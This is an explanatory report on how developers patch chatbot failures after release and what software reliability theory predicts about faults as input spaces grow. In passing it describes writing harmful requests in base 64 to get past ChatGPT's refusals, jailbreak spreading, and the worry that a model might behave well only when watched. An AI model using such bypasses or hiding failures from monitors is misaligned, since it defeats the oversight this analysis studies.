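# Fixing chatbot failures after release, and whether more possible inputs mean more failures

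## How a released chatbot is fixed, and what is being counted

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Modern chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are built around a large language model, which is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The developer then trains the model further so that it behaves acceptably towards users, a stage called post-training. Companies test chatbots before release and continue to change them while they are in use, because users and outside researchers keep finding bad outputs that the testers missed.

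In this report, a *failure* is one output or action that is wrong, harmful or against the developer's stated rules. A *fault* is an underlying weakness that produces a family of similar failures. A *patch* is any change a developer makes to a released system to stop a known failure, from editing one instruction to retraining the model. A good patch removes the fault behind the failure that a user ran into, so it also prevents similar failures. A repair team may therefore be able to fix all the faults even when there are too many possible failures to fix one by one. Whether the faults are few enough for that is an empirical question.

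### Why failures appear after release

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, gave an early explanation of why testers miss so much. It observed that a large model's average error in predicting text falls quite predictably, along a smooth curve, as developers add data, computing power and size. The model's response to a particular input is much harder to predict. Because the model accepts text on any subject, an ability or a harmful habit can stay unknown until somebody happens to supply an input that brings it out.

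Their simplest example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for role-play. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. The researchers also ran an experiment on a task for which language models were not in use. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk score. When the description included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones (for COMPAS the ratio was 1.92). No one had tried to give the model this questionable skill or the bias in how it used it. The researchers think it likely that many more such skills lie undiscovered. That is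 plausible, but one example that they picked themselves cannot show how many.

Developers also can't rely on testing a smaller model first. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) were right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%.

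Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, made the same point at a conference in February 2023. De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku (2023) reported his remarks in the Washington Post in *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, which The Day also ran as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Amodei recalled that while training GPT-3, OpenAI's staff were surprised to find that it could speak Italian and write Python. They learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that it could build websites in JavaScript. He said you have to "deploy it to a million people" before you discover some of what a model can do. The million is a figure of speech, not a measurement, and the remark is about abilities, though Amodei also worried that a developer could make a model very good at cyberattacks and not know it. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of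 large foundation models often surprise their creators*, notes that people discovered chain-of-thought reasoning, the practice of having a model write out its intermediate steps, well after GPT-3 was developed.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is a more direct record of failures and misuse, covering two years of selling access to GPT-3. Staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had capped the length of outputs for that reason. The misuse they then found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, and a pilot study showed that the length caps had little effect on violations. After release, OpenAI both discovered new failures and corrected its beliefs about which ones mattered.

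Testing can miss a failure for two reasons. Some failures are rare, and testers who try a few thousand prompts will probably not hit them. Others are common in real use but absent from the tests because the tests do not resemble real use. More testing of the same kind helps only with the rare failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of the second problem. The company had built a model to work alone for long periods, and its existing tests did not capture the unwanted behaviour that staff saw once they started using the model.

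### The patch cycle

A repair begins when a user posts a screenshot, a researcher writes to the company, or the developer's own monitoring detects a failure. Staff then try to reproduce the failure. This is harder than with ordinary software because a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. When the system also acts on files or websites, staff have to recreate those surroundings too. Partly for this reason, OpenAI admitted in 2026, its replays of past incidents did not always reproduce the same bad action. If staff cannot reproduce a failure, it is hard to fix it or to confirm that a fix has worked.

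The next step is triage, or deciding what to fix first. Developers consider both how often a failure happens and how severe it is, and these often conflict. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile towards some of its first users. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi described the bad conversations as a handful among many thousands, according to WFAE (2023), but the company restricted the product anyway. Triage rules also change with experience. Until spring 2025, OpenAI let its safety tests block a launch mostly where a malicious user could do direct harm, and used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI committed to letting problems like these block a launch too.

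The developer can then ship a quick fix, and there are several kinds.

The quickest fix is usually an edit to the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's text. The edit leaves the model itself unchanged and can go out within hours. For example, when OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, staff edited the system prompt on the same Sunday that they judged the behaviour unacceptable. However, this fix depends on the model following the instruction in every conversation, whatever the user writes.

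A *guard model* is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. By 2022, OpenAI had built classifiers of this general type for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. Adjusting an existing guard model can be quick, but training one for a new kind of failure takes longer. The fault remains in the chatbot, and a badly tuned guard model also blocks harmless requests. Most kinds of patch have this side effect, called *over-refusal*.

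The developer can also restrict a feature to keep people away from inputs that cause failures. Within about three weeks of the launch, Microsoft capped the number of consecutive questions that Bing's testers could ask on one topic. Microsoft had found that long conversations were part of the problem, and 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, so a cap could remove much of the danger with only modest inconvenience to most users.

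In a *rollback*, the developer replaces the released version with an earlier one. The GPT-4o rollback took OpenAI around 24 hours because staff moved traffic over gradually to keep the service stable. A rollback reliably removes any faults the update introduced, but it also discards the update's improvements and restores any faults it had fixed.

The slow fix is more post-training, which changes the model's parameters and so can remove the fault itself. OpenAI describes a fairly standard method. Staff first train the model on good sample answers, then score its responses to many prompts and adjust it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This training can use reported failures. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI said that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong helped it make GPT-4 more accurate. It also said that, after more than six months of safety work, GPT-4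 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content. That figure is the company's own and compares two different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one patch, but it suggests that training can change behaviour a lot. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks.

Alongside the retraining, staff turn the reported failure into a test that later versions must pass. They also check for *regressions*, failures that a later change introduces or brings back. This check matters more for retraining than for a system-prompt edit, because retraining alters the parameters that every answer depends on. OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then merges them into a single model, so it must also test the merged model. It runs this model through its stored tests, has experts talk to it, and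 gives it to a small number of users for comparison with the current version.

OpenAI's long-running model of 2026 went through nearly the whole cycle. After the unwanted behaviour appeared, the company paused internal access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It found that the model tended to lose track of its instructions over long runs and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI said the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and staff rated those that were missed as low in severity. The company then restored limited access. The evidence is thin in places, since OpenAI published no counts and assessed its own repair, but the sequence is a good example of a thorough patch, with retraining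 to correct the fault and a monitor in case the retraining did not fully work.

### Learning from release, and the case against it

Under a policy it calls *iterative deployment*, OpenAI releases a system to a small group, watches for problems, fixes them, and then widens the group. Its 2022 account describes private trials, limits on how much each customer could use, and reviews after incidents. In 2023 the company added that laboratory work is limited because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse the technology, and that society needs time to adjust.

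OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which appeared by March 2025, makes the argument more generally. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) to arrive as a sudden jump. That view justified treating each existing system with exaggerated caution, which is why OpenAI initially withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, each system is the best available evidence about the next, so withholding one means learning less.

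There is good evidence for part of this, since the misuse of GPT-3 did differ from what its makers had feared. But the evidence comes from a company that earns money by releasing models, and without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of the same faults another six months of testing would have found. The 2026 episode also supports small releases better than large ones, because the failures came to light during limited use inside the company. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first author of its 2022 account, has objected to the 2025 version. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage believes it tilts the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

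There is a deeper objection, which is that a developer can repair known failures indefinitely and still not control the system. Scott Alexander made this case on the blog Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers, and users got them within days, for instance by writing a request in base 64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Alexander compared this with an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which had trained a story-writing model to avoid violence. Redwood needed about 6,000 examples of bad outputs to halve the failure rate. Perhaps another 6,000 would halve it again, Alexander guessed, without the rate ever reaching zero. (If the price of a halving did stay constant, a thousandfold reduction would take ten halvings and some 60,000 examples, which is affordable.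 Nothing in the experiment shows that it would stay constant.)

Alexander also doubted that repeated repairs would steadily reduce a chatbot's failures. Trainers want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, and punishing a failure in one respect can cause failures in another. ChatGPT, for example, avoided saying that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question resembled an offensive one. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well only when watched, so its reported failures would be a poor guide to its unreported ones.

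Still, Alexander conceded that, given months or years of repairs, a chatbot might reach the usual standard of computer security, where a few experts can break it and everyone else uses it as its makers intend. On this argument, repair after release stops working once a single failure would be disastrous or the system hides its failures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that scientific curiosity is no reason to run an experiment that might kill everyone, and that the developer should have to show beforehand that it is safe. In support, MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 admission by OpenAI's Leike and Sutskever that methods that rely on human supervision will not scale to systems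 much smarter than people.

OpenAI replied in 2025 that it does not depend on repairs alone. It stacks several defences so that all of them would have to fail together, and it may confine a risky model to trusted users or a controlled setting. Stacking defences is a reasonable answer if they fail independently, but much less so if a single clever input can get past them all. Since then the company has moved some way towards its critics. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance, and it required stronger safeguards for the release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that by December OpenAI was proposing that developers demonstrate sufficient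 safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about everyday chatbot failures. Both accept that repairs lower the failure rate, and neither claims that repairs prove no faults remain. Much then depends on whether each repair removes a fault or only an individual failure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, made a similar distinction when he commented on OpenAI's July 2026 report. He said that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that they are sitting on a "time bomb" if they keep patching the marginal issue.

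### The size of the input space

How bad the second approach would be is a matter of arithmetic. The *input space* is the set of all inputs that a system can receive. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, or 10^5. Each position in a prompt can then hold any of 10^5 tokens, and the number of different prompts of length *n* is

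(10^5)^*n* = 10^(5*n*).

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and 10^1000 of 200 tokens. Doubling the length squares the number of prompts, and each extra token multiplies it by 100,000. Images, files, web pages and the results of the system's own actions add still more possible inputs.

If a chatbot answered a billion 100-token prompts a day for a century, with no repeats, it would answer about 4 × 10^13 prompts, less than one in 10^486 of the possible prompts of that length. Most of the rest are gibberish that no one would type, but even with only ten sensible choices for each token, there would still be 10^100 prompts.

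Developers cannot test every input or repair failures one input at a time, but they can estimate the failure rate by sampling. A random sample of 10,000 user prompts gives an equally precise estimate whether there are 10^500 possible prompts or 10^1000, just as a pollster needs about the same sample size for a large country as for a small one.

### Four quantities

"How many failures are there?" can mean at least four things, and they can move in different directions.

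A *failing input* is an input that produces a failure, and a *fault* is the weakness behind it. The base 64 trick plausibly exploited a single fault, which was that the model could read the encoding but its training to refuse didn't extend to it. That one fault covered every harmful request that anyone could encode.

A *discoverable fault* is one that is likely to show itself within a stated amount of use or search. Suppose that a randomly chosen query triggers a fault with probability *p*. If queries are independent, the chance that the fault appears at least once in *N* queries is

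1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If one query in a million triggers a fault, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of triggering it. The chance rises to 63% with a million queries and 95% with three million. These figures illustrate Amodei's remark, but count queries instead of people. They somewhat overstate the chance of discovery, since users may not notice or report a failure.

*Failures per day* are what users experience. If the chatbot receives *Q* queries a day and each query has probability *p*₁ of triggering the first fault, *p*₂ of triggering the second, and so on, the expected number of failures per day is *Q* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …), provided that no query triggers more than one fault.

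An invented example shows how much the four can differ. A chatbot handles 10 million queries a day and has two faults. One query in 100,000 triggers fault A, and one in a billion triggers fault B. Among the possible 100-token prompts, 10^400 trigger fault A and 10^390 trigger fault B. A fault is "discoverable" if it has at least an even chance of appearing within 30 days of use.

| | At release | A patched | A patched, prompts twice as long | A patched, ten times the use |
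|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing inputs | about 10^400 | 10^390 | 10^890 | 10^390 |
| Faults | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverable faults | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Failures per day | about 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The patch cuts daily failures by a factor of 10,000 but leaves 10^390 failing inputs. Fault B then becomes discoverable as use grows, even though the model has not changed. Reliability theory deals with how quickly faults run out as this process repeats.

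The column for longer prompts rests on three strong assumptions: fault B covers the same share of the larger space, the extra length brings no new faults, and users trigger fault B no more often. Under those assumptions, the number of failing inputs grows by a factor of 10^500 and users notice no difference. If longer inputs do bring new faults, or lead users to inputs the model handles less well, the other rows will rise too, and we would need evidence about real systems to know by how much.

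The trigger probabilities also describe ordinary users, but some people search for failures deliberately. Developers employ testers to do this, which is called *red teaming*, and outsiders write *jailbreaks*, inputs meant to make a model break its developer's rules. A determined searcher may need only an afternoon to find a fault that ordinary use would not expose in a century, so a count of discoverable faults means little unless we know who is searching and for how long.

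## What software reliability theory predicts

Software engineers studied the cycle of release, failure and repair long before chatbots existed. Their reliability theory predicts how quickly a program improves if someone removes each fault the first time it causes a failure. The theory requires knowing how often each fault causes a failure, but not how the program works inside, so we can apply much of it to a neural network, with some care.

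Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, set out to explain why large programs become reliable so slowly. Their explanation depends on how widely faults differ in the share of uses that trigger them.

### From one fault to many

If a share *ε* of uses triggers a particular fault, *t* independent uses all miss it with probability (1 − *ε*)^*t*. For small *ε* this is very nearly

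e^(−*εt*).

If the developer removes the fault the first time it appears, this is also the probability that the fault is still there after *t* uses. A fault triggered by one use in 1,000 has a 37% chance of remaining after 1,000 uses and only about 1 chance in 22,000 of remaining after 10,000. A program with a single fault therefore becomes reliable very quickly once testing is under way.

Large programs contain many faults, which differ widely in *ε*, the chance that a single use triggers them. After *t* uses, each fault contributes on average *ε* × e^(−*εt*) to the failure rate, which is *ε* multiplied by the chance that the fault is still there. After 100,000 uses, a fault that one use in 1,000 triggers is almost certainly gone. A fault that one use in 10 million triggers is almost certainly still present, but it accounts for few of the failures at that stage. Most come from faults that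 about one use in 100,000 triggers. After a million uses, most come from faults that about one use in a million triggers. The program keeps failing because less frequently triggered faults remain after the others are fixed.

To turn this into a formula, suppose that the number of faults with sizes between *ε* and *ε* + d*ε* is (*k*/*ε*) d*ε*, where *k* is a constant. This puts equally many faults in every tenfold band of sizes. Adding up their contributions gives the failure rate per use:

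*E*(*t*) = ∫ *ε* × (*k*/*ε*) × e^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *k* ∫ e^(−*εt*) d*ε* ≈ *k*/*t*.

Each failure leads to one repair, so faults disappear at the rate *E*. Adding up *k*/*t* over time gives a logarithm, and the number of faults remaining is about

*N*(*t*) ≈ *N*₀ − *k* log *t*,

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and the logarithm is the natural one. Ten times as much use cuts the failure rate to a tenth and removes about 2.3*k* faults. Another tenfold cut then takes ten times as much use again.

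Brady and colleagues say this law holds when *N*₀ ≪ *t* ≪ *W*₀, meaning that the program has been used many more times than it had faults at the start, but far fewer times than *W*₀, the number of distinct input states it can process. A popular chatbot should pass the lower limit quickly, but it will never get near the upper one, since there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. The number of possible inputs enters the law only through this upper limit, so squaring that number would raise the limit but would not, by itself, change *k* or the failure rate.

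The paper presents the law as a proof, and its assumptions do imply that *E* × *t* can never exceed a constant smaller than *N*₀. But the claim that *E* × *t* stays close to a constant for a very long time depends on the program having faults of every size, and whether real programs do has to be checked against data.

### Adams's data and other evidence

E. N. Adams published the best-known data in 1984, in an analysis of the fault histories of IBM's mainframe software. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) summarises his figures. In IBM's stable products, some faults caused a failure about every 18 months and others less than once in 5,000 years. More than half caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years. An engineer could therefore remove over 60% of the faults and still reduce the failure rate by less than 3%.

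Faults of every size existed, and most were tiny. Brady and colleagues reanalysed Adams's tables and found that the number of faults at each size followed *ε*^−1 among the smaller faults, as the *k*/*t* law requires, but was nearer *ε*^−1.5 among the larger ones. With this steeper spread, the integral above gives a failure rate that falls only as 1/√*t*, so early progress can be slower than the law implies.

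*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example of such slow progress. It analyses the testing of a military-style command and control system that was repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. This is close to the growth the steeper spread would give, which is the square root of twelve, or about 3.5 times, though with one system the match may be a coincidence.

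*Software reliability* provides a different kind of support, from an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The sizes of individual faults varied widely, and the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of corrected errors. The *k*/*t* law implies this linear decline because, under the law, each repair cuts the failure rate by about the same proportion.

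The law may be too pessimistic over the very long run. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, report Mullen's finding that a log-normal distribution fits Adams's data better than the power law Adams used. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Bishop and Bloomfield explain the fit by the structure of programs. A program has to pass a series of branching points to reach a given line of code, so the chance of reaching that line is the product of the chances at each branch. Products of many varying chances tend towards a log-normal distribution. They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency and found roughly the pattern they expected.

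The bell curve is fairly flat near its peak, and the *k*/*t* law is a good approximation there. The operating systems in the paper's table have a spread (*σ*, in natural-log units) of around 3. With that spread, the density of faults falls to about three quarters of its peak at sizes ten times smaller, under a third at sizes a hundred times smaller, and about 7% at sizes a thousand times smaller. A chatbot has almost no branching code of this kind, but the probability of a failure that needs several unusual features in the same prompt would also be a product of several probabilities. Nobody has shown what spread chatbot failures have.

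### Why *k* counts regions of behaviour

Whether a larger input space contains more faults to find depends on *k*. Brady and colleagues consider a program that divides cleanly into parts of equal quality. If testers run *t* tests on one *K*-th of the program, that part receives as much testing as it would if they spread *Kt* tests over the whole, so its failure rate is *k*/(*Kt*). The part therefore behaves like a program whose constant is *k*/*K*. If quality is uniform, *k* is proportional to the size of the region tested.

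The parts in the argument add to one another because each has its own code and its own mistakes. Inputs that exercise the same code belong to the same region, however many there are, so the argument does not support measuring "size" by the number of possible inputs. For example, a program that adds two 8-digit binary numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs, while one that adds two 64-digit binary numbers has about 3 × 10^38. Both use the same procedure for adding, so a mistake in it might make about the same share of sums wrong. The 64-digit version may have a few extra faults, perhaps in how it handles very large totals, but it doesn't have 10^33 times as many.

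The same reasoning applies to prompts. Going from 100 tokens to 200 multiplies the number of possible prompts by 10^500. Since *k* can't exceed the number of faults, if it grew in proportion the model would need more than 10^500 separate faults, which is absurd even for a network with trillions of parameters. Most of the extra prompts reword or pad requests that the model already handles in some way. They add no new faults if the model handles them well or badly for the same reasons as before.

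Longer prompts can add faults when they require new behaviour. A model that accepts a 300-page contract has to connect a clause on page 5 with an exception on page 290. A model that holds long conversations has to keep following its instructions after hours of pressure from a user. Each of these is a new region that may have its own faults. Doubling the number of such regions should roughly double *k*.

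Doubling a program's features could more than double its faults if faults arise from combinations of features. Ten features make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the features roughly quadruples the places where two of them can interact badly. Brady and colleagues leave such correlations out. Even so, the number of pairs grows far more slowly than the number of possible prompts. Measurement is the harder problem, because an engineer can count the modules of a conventional program, but there is no agreed way to count a neural network's regions of behaviour.

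### A worst-case limit

A developer who cannot estimate *k* may still be able to guess the total number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit that requires only this number. They start from the same contribution, *ε* × e^(−*εt*), and ask how large it can possibly be. It is small when *ε* is large, because the fault has probably gone, and small when *ε* is tiny, because the fault rarely matters. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − *εt*) × e^(−*εt*) = 0, so the worst size is *ε* = 1/*t*. A fault of that size contributes 1/(e × *t*), where e is about 2.718. With *N* faults, the expected failure rate can therefore be no higher than

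*N*/(e × *t*).

For example, suppose a system starts with 1,000 faults and is used a million times, and each fault is repaired when it first appears. The limit is 1,000/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 1 failure in 2,700 uses. The system would reach that limit only if all 1,000 faults were exactly the worst size. If they were instead spread evenly over five tenfold bands around that size, the *k*/*t* law would give about 1 failure in 11,500 uses.

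Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several records of real failures. In a set of experimental programs with 31 known faults, most times between failures were longer than the limit required. Only one fell far short, and it came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. A telephone switch's reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the limit, but it dropped after long use, apparently when new sites with different set-ups began using the switch. The real number of faults in the switch was unknown, so they assumed 50% more than engineers had found. These comparisons give reasonable support only for a rough limit on conventional software.

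An engineer can also use the limit to estimate the minimum number of faults, *N*, that a system started with. By the 130th failure of the command and control system, the total running time was about 70 times the mean time to the next failure. This ratio cannot exceed *N*/e, so the system must have started with at least 190 faults, 60 more than the testers had found. The estimate relies on perfect repair and steady conditions, but a chatbot developer with good logs could try the same calculation.

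The theory also implies that operating experience can prove little about disasters. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even if *k* were only 1, a system would need about a billion hours of operation to reach that rate by finding and repairing faults, which is over 100,000 years for a single aircraft. Brady and colleagues note that the same equations can be applied to the most serious kinds of fault alone, provided there are enough of them. This class may have a much smaller *k*, but the required number of uses is still *k* divided by the acceptable failure rate.

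### How fast discoveries would come

The *k*/*t* law gives a simple formula for the pace of discovery. Between a cumulative use of *t*₁ and a later one of *t*₂, users reveal about

*k* × log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

faults. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. It takes *k* = 50, an invented value, since no published measurement gives *k* for a chatbot. (The command and control system revealed 90 faults during its twelvefold increase in running time, which works out at an average *k* of about 37, so 50 is at least a possible size for a real program.)

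With *k* = 50, each tenfold rise in cumulative use reveals about 115 faults (50 × 2.303). The number revealed per year depends on how use grows.

| Year after release | New faults, steady daily use | New faults, cumulative use quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 35 | 69 |
| 3rd | 20 | 69 |
| 4th | 14 | 69 |
| 6th | 9 | 69 |
| 10th | 5 | 69 |

With steady use, the sixth year raises cumulative use by a fifth, so about 9 new faults appear that year (50 × log(6/5)). If cumulative use instead quadruples every year, about 69 new faults appear each year (50 × log 4) for as long as that growth lasts. A team that can repair 40 faults a year would keep up with steady use. With cumulative use quadrupling every year, even though the model had not become worse, the team's backlog would grow by about 29 faults a year.

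The growing service would still become more reliable for each user if the team could keep up. Each year, the failure rate per use would fall to a quarter of its previous value while the number of uses quadrupled, so the developer would receive as many reports of new faults as before. A chatbot can therefore improve steadily even if new failures are reported at a constant rate. To tell whether it is improving, we need to divide the number of failures by the amount of use.

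### What a new feature does

The calculation so far assumes that the product doesn't change. In practice, developers keep adding features, such as image input or web browsing, and each one adds places where faults can exist.

If *k* is still 50 and the chatbot has handled a billion queries, its failure rate is 50 in a billion, or 1 in 20 million. Suppose the developer then adds image input, a region one fifth as large with a *k* of 10, and 1% of queries use it. After another 10 million queries, 100,000 have included images. By the *k*/*t* law, image queries fail at a rate of 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. Averaged over all queries, that is 1 failure in a million, so image input now causes about 20 times as many failures as the rest of the chatbot. The two cause failures at the same rate only about 250 million queries after image input was added.

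This result does not depend on the 1% figure. If 10% of queries had used images, each image query would have been a tenth as likely to fail after the same period, and the total would have been the same. Brady and colleagues point out this cancellation for ordinary code, where parts that run less often also receive less testing. They also note that building a program from well-tested parts improves it, but the new code soon accounts for most of the remaining failures.

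In the long run, the feature raises the chatbot's total *k* from 50 to 60 and the number of discoveries per tenfold rise in use from 115 to 138. The effect is larger at first, while the new region is almost untested. A developer that adds features faster than old ones mature will always have some in that early period.

### Do chatbots meet the assumptions?

Bishop and Bloomfield list three assumptions: removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, the way people use the program stays stable, and someone detects and corrects every fault as soon as it causes a failure. Using average failure rates also assumes that nobody is deliberately looking for faults. None of these four assumptions fully holds for chatbots, and the consequences differ for each.

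The theory still largely holds when repairs are imperfect. Brady and colleagues mention that models in which repairs are only 85% effective lead to a similar analysis. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a repair that replaces one fault with another. In the long run, the limit on the new fault's failure rate becomes nearly the same as the limit on the old one's. Missed detection matters more, because if a fault has to cause *d* failures on average before anybody fixes it, the worst-case limit is *d* times higher. If chatbot users report so few failures that only one in 100 leads to a repair, the limit in the example with 1,000 faults rises from 1 failure in 2,700 uses to 1 in 27.

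Retraining is riskier than an ordinary repair because it can introduce faults repeatedly. In the biological half of Brady and colleagues' paper, selection removes harmful mutations from a species while new ones keep appearing, so the failure rate levels off when mutations are removed as fast as they appear. The same would hold for a chatbot whose updates add faults at a steady rate. A fault is removed only after it causes at least one failure, so if updates add 20 faults for every billion uses, the failure rate can't settle below 20 per billion unless regression tests catch some of them first. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad repair can do. For safety-critical software, they see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the system for a long time afterwards without a failure.

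**Stable use.** A system can lose much of its apparent reliability when people change how they use it. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a program with a starting block and two branches of equal length, where testers send 99% of their tests down one branch. If users then divide their time equally between the branches, the worst-case limit on failures rises 17-fold, because the less-tested branch now runs 50 times as often as it did in testing. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience of software development that a program one team has tested until it rarely fails will often show important faults quite quickly when a different tester takes over. Testing removes the faults that the tests reach and leaves others for anyone who uses the program differently, which is what Brady and colleagues mean by Murphy's law.

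The way people use chatbots keeps shifting as they find new purposes for them. If the shifts eventually average out, Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to peak temporarily but have the same long-term limit. If people keep moving into areas that hardly anyone had tried, the peaks will keep coming. This is also a reason to use several quite different groups of testers at once. Brady and colleagues recommend running test stages in parallel, since each tester then finds faults more often than if they took turns.

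In his 2002 paper, Bishop assumes that faults are separable, with each one in a single block of code where an engineer can correct it. A neural network has no such blocks. One change in training may remove a broad weakness and the thousands of failures related to it, which is a better result than the theory predicts. The same change may also weaken good behaviour elsewhere, as happens when a model starts refusing harmless requests (over-refusal).

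If each patch blocked only the exact prompt somebody reported, every failing prompt would in effect be a separate fault. With 10^390 faults instead of 1,000, the limit *N*/(e × *t*) would be so far above 1 that it would be useless. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the extreme case, a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults. Its failure rate stays the same however long people test and correct it.

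A fault's size depends on who is using the system, so a billion ordinary conversations are poor evidence about attacks. One partial remedy is to count attacks separately. If red teamers have made a million attempts, developers have promptly fixed the fault behind each success, and *k* for attacks is again 50, about one further attempt in 20,000 should succeed. An attacker with an automated tool can make 20,000 attempts. The estimate also assumes that attackers try the same kinds of attack as the red team, but a good attacker will avoid those.

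A delay in repairing a fault does more harm once someone publishes how to trigger it. In ordinary use, a fault that took a million uses to appear will typically take about another million to reappear, so a delay of a few days does little harm. But once somebody posts a working jailbreak, thousands of people may copy it within hours.

### Could the faults be inexhaustible?

The formulas above assume a finite number of faults. Computer security experts disagree about whether that assumption makes sense for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let somebody violate a system's security rules. Spring (2023) describes the disagreement in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*. The security writer Dan Geer has argued that vulnerabilities are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the market in them. Bruce Schneier, also a security writer, considers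 them plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones helps a great deal. Spring goes further and concludes that there will always be more vulnerabilities.

He starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Listing every insecure state a program can enter requires knowing which states it enters and whether the sequence ever ends. A general method for doing that would solve the halting problem, so none exists. A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs do.

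Turing's proof concerns a machine with unlimited memory. Real computers are finite, but Spring argues that the unlimited machine is the better model for a program connected to a network or a person, because such a program can go on reading and writing indefinitely. He adds that a finite machine is no easier to check in practice. An isolated program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,400,000,000 possible states. He estimates that about 10^1,000,000 combinations would remain even if engineers could summarise each kilobyte in a single verified statement.

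This is a strong argument against promises to find every vulnerability by exhaustive checking, but a much weaker argument that every program has endless vulnerabilities. The lack of a general method for listing vulnerabilities doesn't show that a program has infinitely many, or even any. The huge numbers are counts of states, and Spring treats all equivalent insecure states as one vulnerability. He has no comparable estimate of how many such groups there are. The number of insecure states can therefore differ from the number of vulnerabilities, just as the number of failing prompts can differ from the number of faults. He also admits that "dense", the word security writers like to use, is wrong as a mathematical term here, because vulnerabilities have no natural order that would let another always lie between two. However, he leaves out design flaws, and including them could only add to the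 total.

His practical advice is still sound despite these objections. If we should always expect another vulnerability, it makes sense to distribute patches quickly and to build systems that can withstand a successful attack. He also suggests restricting some programs to simple, strictly defined input formats, which would eliminate a class of flaws in how they read input. In reliability theory terms, this would make *k* smaller. A general chatbot probably could not adopt this remedy, since its purpose is to accept whatever people write.

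The *k*/*t* law and Spring's conclusion can be reconciled. With *k* = 50, going from a billion uses to a trillion would reveal about 345 more faults, and developers would never find the last one, but the failure rate would fall by a factor of a thousand. Ordinary users can therefore tolerate an endless supply of faults if the remaining ones cause failures less and less often.

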